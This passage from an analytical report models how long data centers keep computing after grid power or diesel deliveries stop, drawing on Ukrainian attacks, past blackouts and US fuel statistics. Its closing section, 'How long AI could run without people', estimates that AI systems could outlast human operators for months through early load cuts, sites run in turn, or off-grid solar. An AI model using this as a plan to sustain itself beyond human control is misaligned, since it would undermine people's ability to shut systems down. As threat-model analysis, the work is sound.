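Stored fuel can't protect a data center from a direct attack. Russian forces damaged a Datagroup data center in Kyiv on 25 September 2026, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. The next day, an attack forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down and interrupted several television channels, as Meduza reported in *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). On 19 October, a missile destroyed a Datagroup data center, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

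In Nigeria, the data center company MainOne has built dedicated lines to substations to reduce its use of diesel. Its chief executive told DCD in 2022 that it gets grid power at least 96 percent of the time, which leaves up to 350 hours a year without it. That is more than the 200 hours of an emergency standby rating, but only about a third of the hours HUB787 ran in six weeks. MainOne's experience is evidence that generators can handle frequent use, but it doesn't show that a data center can manage without a grid.

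DCD also described how the war in Ukraine led European data centers to prepare for winter blackouts. Operators that had kept their tanks 60 percent full filled them to more than 90 percent. A tank that holds 48 hours of fuel when full would last about 29 hours at 60 percent, even if the engines could draw all of the fuel. The 15 percent deduction suggested earlier could therefore be too small when an operator doesn't say how full its tanks are.

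### What caused the failures

The table sorts the failures and near failures by cause. Some sites appear more than once because they had several problems.

| Cause | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel ran out although tanks, pumps and engines worked | None named | The Infomart in Dallas may have come within hours |
| Fuel present but out of reach | Internap and Peer 1, both after flooding | Internap went dark, and Peer 1 carried fuel by hand |
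| Flood damage to tanks or electrical equipment | Datagram, Punta las Marías | Datagram was down for about five days, and the cable station for up to three |
| Failed transfer to backup | Availity's provider in Dallas | Availity's main network went down |
| Engine failure, including bad fuel | Datagram's street generator, unnamed Texas sites | Datagram had to find a replacement, and the effects in Texas are mostly unknown |
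| Cooling | Peer 1, CyrusOne, unnamed Texas sites | Peer 1 switched off a few customers, and CyrusOne had minor problems |
| Maintenance work | De Novo | Services were down for nearly six hours |
| Direct attack | Datagroup, Cosmonova | Two sites shut down, one of them permanently, and a third was damaged |
| Cause not published | Sites used by Greyhound and Medi-Cal, Austin's city data center | Services went down |

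Flooding is the main known cause of power loss during these grid failures. Of the four named cases with a published cause, three began with a flood (Internap, Datagram and Punta las Marías), and the fourth was the failed transfer in Dallas. Internap's generators ran out of fuel after the flood, but storing more diesel in the basement wouldn't have helped.

Four cases are too few to give a failure rate, and they aren't a random sample. Internap and Datagram were close to each other, were hit by the same storm, and both depended on fuel in a basement. A site like NorthTown keeps its fuel beside the engines at ground level, so it doesn't need basement pumps, but deep water could still reach both the tanks and the engines. As with the Iberian blackout, much of the evidence comes from companies that kept running, some of which gave their accounts years later.

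Fuel shortages may be rarer in this record than they would be in a longer regional blackout. Digital Realty's Texas sites got grid power back within 14 hours each time, and Peer 1 needed only a few dozen gallons of fuel an hour. A 120 MW site would need more than 1,000 tankers of diesel to run on generators for 42 days, as HUB787 did.

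## Estimating how much computing survives a stop in grid power or fuel

If the grid failed over a wide area and fuel deliveries stopped, most data centers would probably go offline within two or three days. They would stop at different times, because some have no backup and others store several days of fuel. Operators who switched off most of their servers early could keep a small share of the computing running for weeks.

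### The surviving-share rule

The surviving share at time *t* is the share of a fleet's computing at sites whose autonomy is longer than *t*:

S(*t*) = computing at sites with autonomy above *t* ÷ computing at all sites

Suppose a fleet has two sites of equal size, one with 12 hours of fuel and one with 48. The surviving share of computing is 100 percent for the first 12 hours, 50 percent until hour 48, and zero after that.

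The rule applies only to sites that have lost grid power. If a blackout hits 40 percent of a fleet's computing and 20 percent of that computing has no backup, the fleet loses 8 percent of its computing at first.

Outsiders rarely know how much computing a site does, so they usually estimate it from power draw. This can mislead, because newer chips do more work per megawatt. If halls without backup draw 20 percent of a fleet's power but their chips do twice as much work per megawatt as the rest, those halls do a third of the computing. The surviving share would then start at 67 percent, not the 80 percent estimated from power draw.

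### European internet exchanges

In October 2026, Shreedhar and colleagues applied this rule to 552 buildings that host Europe's internet exchanges. They counted each exchange in each building as one "presence", so a building with five exchanges counts five times.

Operators don't publish how long their buildings can run without grid power, so the study assumed that those with only a UPS last 0.25 hours, those with the minimum fuel in the Tier Standard last 12 hours, and the best-supplied last 48 hours.

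In the study's most severe breakup of the continental grid, before it allowed for overloaded equipment, buildings with 51.7 percent of the presences lose grid power. If they all have 12 hours of fuel, nothing goes offline until hour 12, and then all 51.7 percent does. With a mix of classes, the single step splits in two:

- If half the buildings have only a UPS, a two-hour blackout takes 25.8 percent of presences offline.
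- If a quarter of the buildings have 48 hours of fuel and the rest have 12, a 16-hour blackout takes 38.6 percent offline.

These results are close to one half and three quarters of 51.7 percent, so they follow almost directly from the assumed classes. Across 200 random choices of which buildings had only a UPS, the loss in the two-hour blackout ranged from 22.3 to 29.5 percent, because some buildings host far more exchanges than others. The loss could vary more for an AI fleet, since a few very large sites may do much of its computing.

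The table applies the rule to five real blackouts, using the longest duration the study lists for each. It shows the share of affected sites that would still be running when the blackout ended if they received no fuel deliveries. In the mixed fleet, which the study also tested, half the sites have only a UPS, a quarter have 12 hours of fuel and a quarter have 48 hours.

| Blackout | Longest duration | All sites have 12 hours | Mixed fleet | All sites have 48 hours |
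|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, August 2019 | 45 minutes | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Continental Europe, November 2006 | Under 2 hours | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Spain, April 2025 | 16 hours | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Italy, September 2003 | 18 hours | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Texas, February 2021 | 4 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Extra fuel prevents a shutdown only if the blackout ends before that fuel runs out. Going from 12 to 48 hours of fuel would have helped in Spain and Italy, but it makes no difference in a two-hour blackout and only delays the shutdown in a four-day one.

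Shreedhar and colleagues checked the rule against the Iberian blackout. If every site had 12 hours of fuel, the 13 exchanges that operate only in Spain would have gone offline, and the six that operate only in Portugal would have been exactly at the limit. But eight data center operators kept their sites there running, either because they had more fuel or because local power returned before the whole grid did. The 12-hour assumption is therefore pessimistic.

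### If the grid fails and deliveries stop

No public register lists how long each data center can run without grid power, so a calculation for a whole fleet must start from assumptions. Suppose a fleet draws 1,000 MW, including cooling, and its computing is proportional to its power. Assume that 20 percent of this load has no backup, 30 percent has 24 hours of fuel, 40 percent has 48 hours and 10 percent has 72 hours.

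| Time since the grid failed | Load still running | Surviving share | Energy used by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24 hours | 800 MW | 80% | 19,200 MWh |
| 24 to 48 hours | 500 MW | 50% | 31,200 MWh |
| 48 to 72 hours | 100 MW | 10% | 33,600 MWh |
| After 72 hours | 0 | 0% | 33,600 MWh |

The fleet's fuel can produce 33,600 MWh, enough to run all 1,000 MW for about 34 hours, but the fleet doesn't all shut down at the same time. A fifth of it stops immediately, half is off after one day, and nine tenths is off after two.

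The fuel amounts to about 8,800 cubic meters, or 290 tanker loads. Some of it may be out of reach, and the 15 percent deduction suggested earlier would make the steps come sooner. But AI training sites draw about 82 percent of their design load on average, which makes the fuel last about a fifth longer. The two corrections almost cancel, so steps at 24, 48 and 72 hours are still reasonable. In a real fleet, the steps would merge into a gradual decline because sites differ in weather, load and fuel levels.

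The figure of 20 percent without backup is probably too high for US data centers as a whole. Fairwater Atlanta, the clearest known case of a site without backup, accounts for about 2 percent of their load even at the higher estimate of its power. The figure is more plausible for the newest AI sites or for one company's training fleet.

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. When the share without backup changes, the other groups keep their relative sizes. In the start-failure rows, the failure rate is 5 percent and each hall has four engines, as in the earlier example, and a hall short of an engine is assumed to lose all its computing.

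| Assumption | After 12 hours | After 36 hours | After 60 hours | Equivalent time at full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example fleet | 80% | 50% | 10% | 34 hours |
| Every site has backup | 100% | 63% | 13% | 42 hours |
| 40% has no backup | 60% | 38% | 8% | 25 hours |
| Start failures, one spare engine per hall | 78% | 49% | 10% | 33 hours |
| Start failures, no spare engines | 65% | 41% | 8% | 27 hours |
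| 24 more hours of fuel at every site with backup | 80% | 80% | 50% | 53 hours |

After the first day, the amount of stored fuel matters most. An extra day of fuel adds more running time than giving every site a generator. Generators that fail to start make little difference if each hall has a spare. The row without spares overstates the loss, because a hall missing one engine could keep most of its servers on. A 10 percent failure rate, which the Iberian record doesn't rule out, would lower the share of computing running at the start from 80 to 72 percent.

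### Cutting the load to a tenth

Operators could make the fuel last about ten times as long by switching off nine tenths of their servers, along with the engines they no longer need. The table compares doing this as soon as the grid fails with waiting a day to see whether power returns. It shows computing as a percentage of the fleet's normal level.

| Time since the grid failed | Full load throughout | Cut to 10% at once | Cut to 10% after 24 hours |
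|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 80% | 8% | 80% |
| 36 hours | 50% | 8% | 5% |
| 60 hours | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 7 days | 0% | 8% | 5% |
| 15 days | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 25 days | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 35 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three columns use the same 33,600 MWh. Cutting the load immediately keeps some computing going for 30 days. If operators wait a day, the sites with 24 hours of fuel have already run out, and the last site stops on day 21.

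These times assume that the remaining engines can use all the fuel on their site, which is harder where each engine has its own tank.

An operator with several sites could make the fuel last even longer by starting each site only when the previous one had run out. A load of 10 MW, 1 percent of the example fleet, could then run for about 140 days. Engine failures should not prevent this. At 80 percent load, 3 MW generators would run for a total of about 14,000 engine-hours. With an average of 1,100 hours between failures, about 13 of the fleet's more than 260 generators would break down. Keeping the waiting sites ready to start is harder, because their starter batteries, controls and network equipment also need power.

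### If the grid fails but fuel still arrives

With full deliveries, the example fleet would stay at 80 percent for as long as its engines kept working. Partial deliveries can also prevent a complete shutdown. The table assumes that trucks start arriving immediately and that each site gets the same fraction of the fuel it needs. Once its tanks are empty, a site cuts its load to match its deliveries.

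| Time since the grid failed | No deliveries | Half the fuel arrives | All the fuel arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 24 to 48 hours | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 48 to 72 hours | 10% | 65% | 80% |
| 72 to 96 hours | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| 96 to 144 hours | 0% | 45% | 80% |
| After 144 hours | 0% | 40% | 80% |

With half the fuel, the surviving share settles at 40 percent instead of falling to zero. This assumes operators reduce the load in time, since a site at full load would empty its tanks between deliveries and go down completely. Over a month, repairs matter as much as fuel. If nobody fixed broken engines, sites like the 44-engine example could carry only about 56 percent of their load by day 30, which would reduce the 80 percent surviving share to about 45 percent.

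Whether a whole country has enough diesel is a separate question. If the Department of Energy's estimate of 35 GW of US backup generation is right, running all of it would take 9.2 million liters of diesel an hour, or 1.4 million barrels a day.

That is close to what it would take to run every US data center. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, reports a 2030 forecast of about twice current use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2030 figure at 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity. Current use is therefore about 325 TWh a year, an average load of 37 GW.

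A separate estimate is somewhat lower. *美國資料中心需求上修至 194 GW，2035 年將占全國 20% 用電* (2026), a report by Taiwan's TechNews on a BloombergNEF forecast, puts data centers' current share of US electricity use at 5.9 percent. If the US uses about 4,300 TWh a year, data centers draw an average of 29 GW.

Official statistics count diesel and heating oil together as "distillate". EconoTimes' *U.S. Refinery Utilization Rose to 97.8% in Week Ended Nov. 27* (2026) reported distillate use of 3.8 million barrels a day over four weeks and output of 5.5 million for late November 2026. Weekly tables from EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, show exports of 1.2 to 1.4 million barrels a day in October and November 2026.

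| Flow of diesel and heating oil | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 35 GW of generators | 1.4 |
| All US data centers at their current average load | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| All US data centers in 2030, at 74 GW | 2.9 |
| US use, November 2026 | 3.8 |
| US output, November 2026 | 5.5 |
| US exports, October and November 2026 | 1.2 to 1.4 |

The generators would increase national diesel use by more than a third, but the United States could cover most or all of the increase by keeping the diesel it normally exports. The government might have to order sellers to keep it in the country, because foreign buyers also need fuel. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) reported in September that a tight world market was giving US sellers a reason to export more.

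That calculation works only while refineries keep running. If they stopped, the country would have to rely on its stocks, which EconoTimes' *US commercial crude stocks rise 3.3 million barrels in week* (2026) put at 106.8 million barrels on 27 November. That would supply 35 GW of generators for 77 days if nobody else used any, or for about 21 days if other use continued as normal. The real times would be shorter, because some of the stock fills pipelines and the bottoms of tanks and is hard to use.

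Stocks were also low for the season, at 8 percent below the five-year average. In September, EIA forecast that they would stay below the lowest level of the previous five years through much of 2027. A long blackout in that period would start with less fuel in reserve than usual.

Filling the generators' tanks before a blackout is a much smaller task than supplying them during one. A 48-hour supply for 35 GW is about 2.8 million barrels, less than 3 percent of the national stock. The fuel system already handles changes of that size. In one week of October 2026, distillate demand rose by 475,000 barrels a day, or 3.3 million barrels over the week, according to Reuters' *US crude and distillate inventories fall, gasoline stocks rise, EIA says* (2026).

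Judging by the national totals, the country is therefore unlikely to run short of diesel in the first weeks. Terminals without power and the need for about 7,300 tanker loads a day are more likely to limit supply. In a regional blackout, generators would need less fuel in total, but all of it would have to go to that region.

The balance gets worse as data centers grow. By 2030, running them all on diesel would take 2.9 million barrels a day, while US output now exceeds domestic use by only 1.7 million. BloombergNEF expects 194 GW of data center demand by 2035, according to TechNews. If data centers were drawing half of that during a national blackout, their diesel generators would burn about 3.8 million barrels a day, as much as the whole country uses now, though many sites may have other kinds of backup by then.

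### If deliveries stop but the grid stays up

When only fuel deliveries stop, data centers keep computing on grid power. But every hour they spend on generators uses fuel they can't replace, which leaves them less protected against later outages.

The total time the generators have run determines how much protection is left. Suppose the example fleet loses grid power for six hours a day. After four days, the sites with 24 hours of fuel have none left, and each later grid failure immediately stops half the fleet instead of a fifth. After eight days, only the sites with 72 hours of fuel can run through a failure.

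Tests also use fuel. A generator that runs for 150 hours a year at a quarter of its rated load would empty a 6,500-gallon tank in about eight months, while one that runs for less than three hours a year, as at Microsoft, would hardly use any.

If another emergency order allowed it, grid operators might call on data centers' backup generators, which would burn the same fuel. A data center can replace that fuel while deliveries continue, but without them it would be giving up its own reserve to prevent a blackout. That might still be worthwhile, since a blackout would stop halls that have no backup.

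The grid probably couldn't stay reliable forever without diesel. Repair crews drive diesel trucks, and many coal plants get their fuel by diesel train. A long stop in diesel deliveries could therefore cause the grid to fail when data centers' fuel tanks are already partly empty.

### Training and serving AI models

A blackout delays a training run but usually doesn't destroy it. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and the other data needed to continue. If the GPUs stop, the run loses only the work done since the last checkpoint.

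A UPS can give the site time to save one more checkpoint. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a checkpoint takes 14 bytes for each. The checkpoint would be 14 terabytes, and storage that writes 100 gigabytes a second would save it in 140 seconds. A five-minute battery would last long enough, provided the storage also has power and the cooling lasts. The GPUs at Fairwater Atlanta have no UPS, so a training run there would have to resume from its last regular checkpoint.

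A training run loses little work if it saves checkpoints often. At the earlier estimate of $1.37 an hour for each GPU, losing an hour of work on 100,000 GPUs wastes about $137,000. Leaving the same GPUs idle for three days costs almost $10 million, but stored fuel can't prevent that in a long blackout. Large training runs can take months, according to Newkirk and colleagues, and a 48-hour fuel supply would advance a 90-day run by only about 2 percent.

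Serving a trained model (running it to answer requests) is a better use of scarce fuel because it can work on a small fraction of the GPUs. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, a site with 100,000 GPUs has a design load of about 131 MW, so a 48-hour supply of diesel is about 1,650 cubic meters. The table shows how long that supply would last with fewer GPUs running, assuming the same 3 MW generators as before.

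| GPUs running | Load | Generators running | How long the fuel lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 131 MW | 55 | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 13.1 MW | 6 | 19 days |
| 5,000 | 6.6 MW | 3 | 38 days |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 1 | 177 days |

If one copy of a large model needs a rack of 72 GPUs, 1,000 GPUs could run 13 copies. The 177-day estimate is a best case, because the power used by storage, networking and building controls doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of GPUs. If those systems needed another 1 MW, the fuel would last about 110 days. The generator in use would also break down a few times over several months, but the site would have dozens of others.

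Users could lose their connection to the model much sooner, because exchange buildings with 12 hours of fuel would go offline on the first day. A private line would help only if the equipment that amplifies its signal also had power. A site could still run software for its own operator or exchange data with other sites that remained connected.

Many users would also be offline, so demand for ordinary chatbots would probably fall along with supply. Hospitals, government agencies and military users with their own generators might still want access, and they would compete with the data center for diesel.

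Sites with their own gas supply follow a different clock, which depends on how long the pipeline delivers gas.

### How long AI could run without people

We can use these calculations to test the claim that AI systems would stop working soon after people stopped running power plants and fuel trucks. The systems could keep running for minutes or months, depending on how the sites use their fuel.

GPU halls without backup would stop as soon as the grid failed. The rest of the example fleet would be off after three days at full load, or after about a month if software immediately cut the load to a tenth. About 1 percent of the GPUs could last for four or five months, but only with careful preparation, such as arranging for sites to run in turn.

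All these times are measured from when the grid fails, which could be some time after its operators stop work. Any hours that power plants ran unattended would add to these times.

The lack of mechanics might not matter much in the first few days. A well-maintained engine that nobody repairs has about a 94 percent chance of still running after two days and 51 percent after thirty. A site at a tenth of its load could lose most of its engines and still have enough, as long as its controls started others automatically. A leaking coolant pipe, a clogged fuel filter or a tripped breaker would be a harder problem, since someone usually has to fix these by hand.

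All AI computing would therefore stop within a week only if no large site reduced its load early. Keeping some of it running for a year would require a source of power other than stored diesel.

Solar panels with batteries are the most plausible power source. Newkirk and colleagues found that one such design would be the cheapest way to power new AI sites in 85 percent of US locations, once the value of opening sooner is included. With faster delivery of gas turbines, the figure fell to 55 percent. They modeled panels that last 25 years and batteries that need replacing after 13.

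If 1 percent of a fleet's computing ran on off-grid solar sites, the surviving share would level off near 1 percent instead of falling to zero. It would then decline slowly as servers, pumps and power electronics failed and nobody replaced them.
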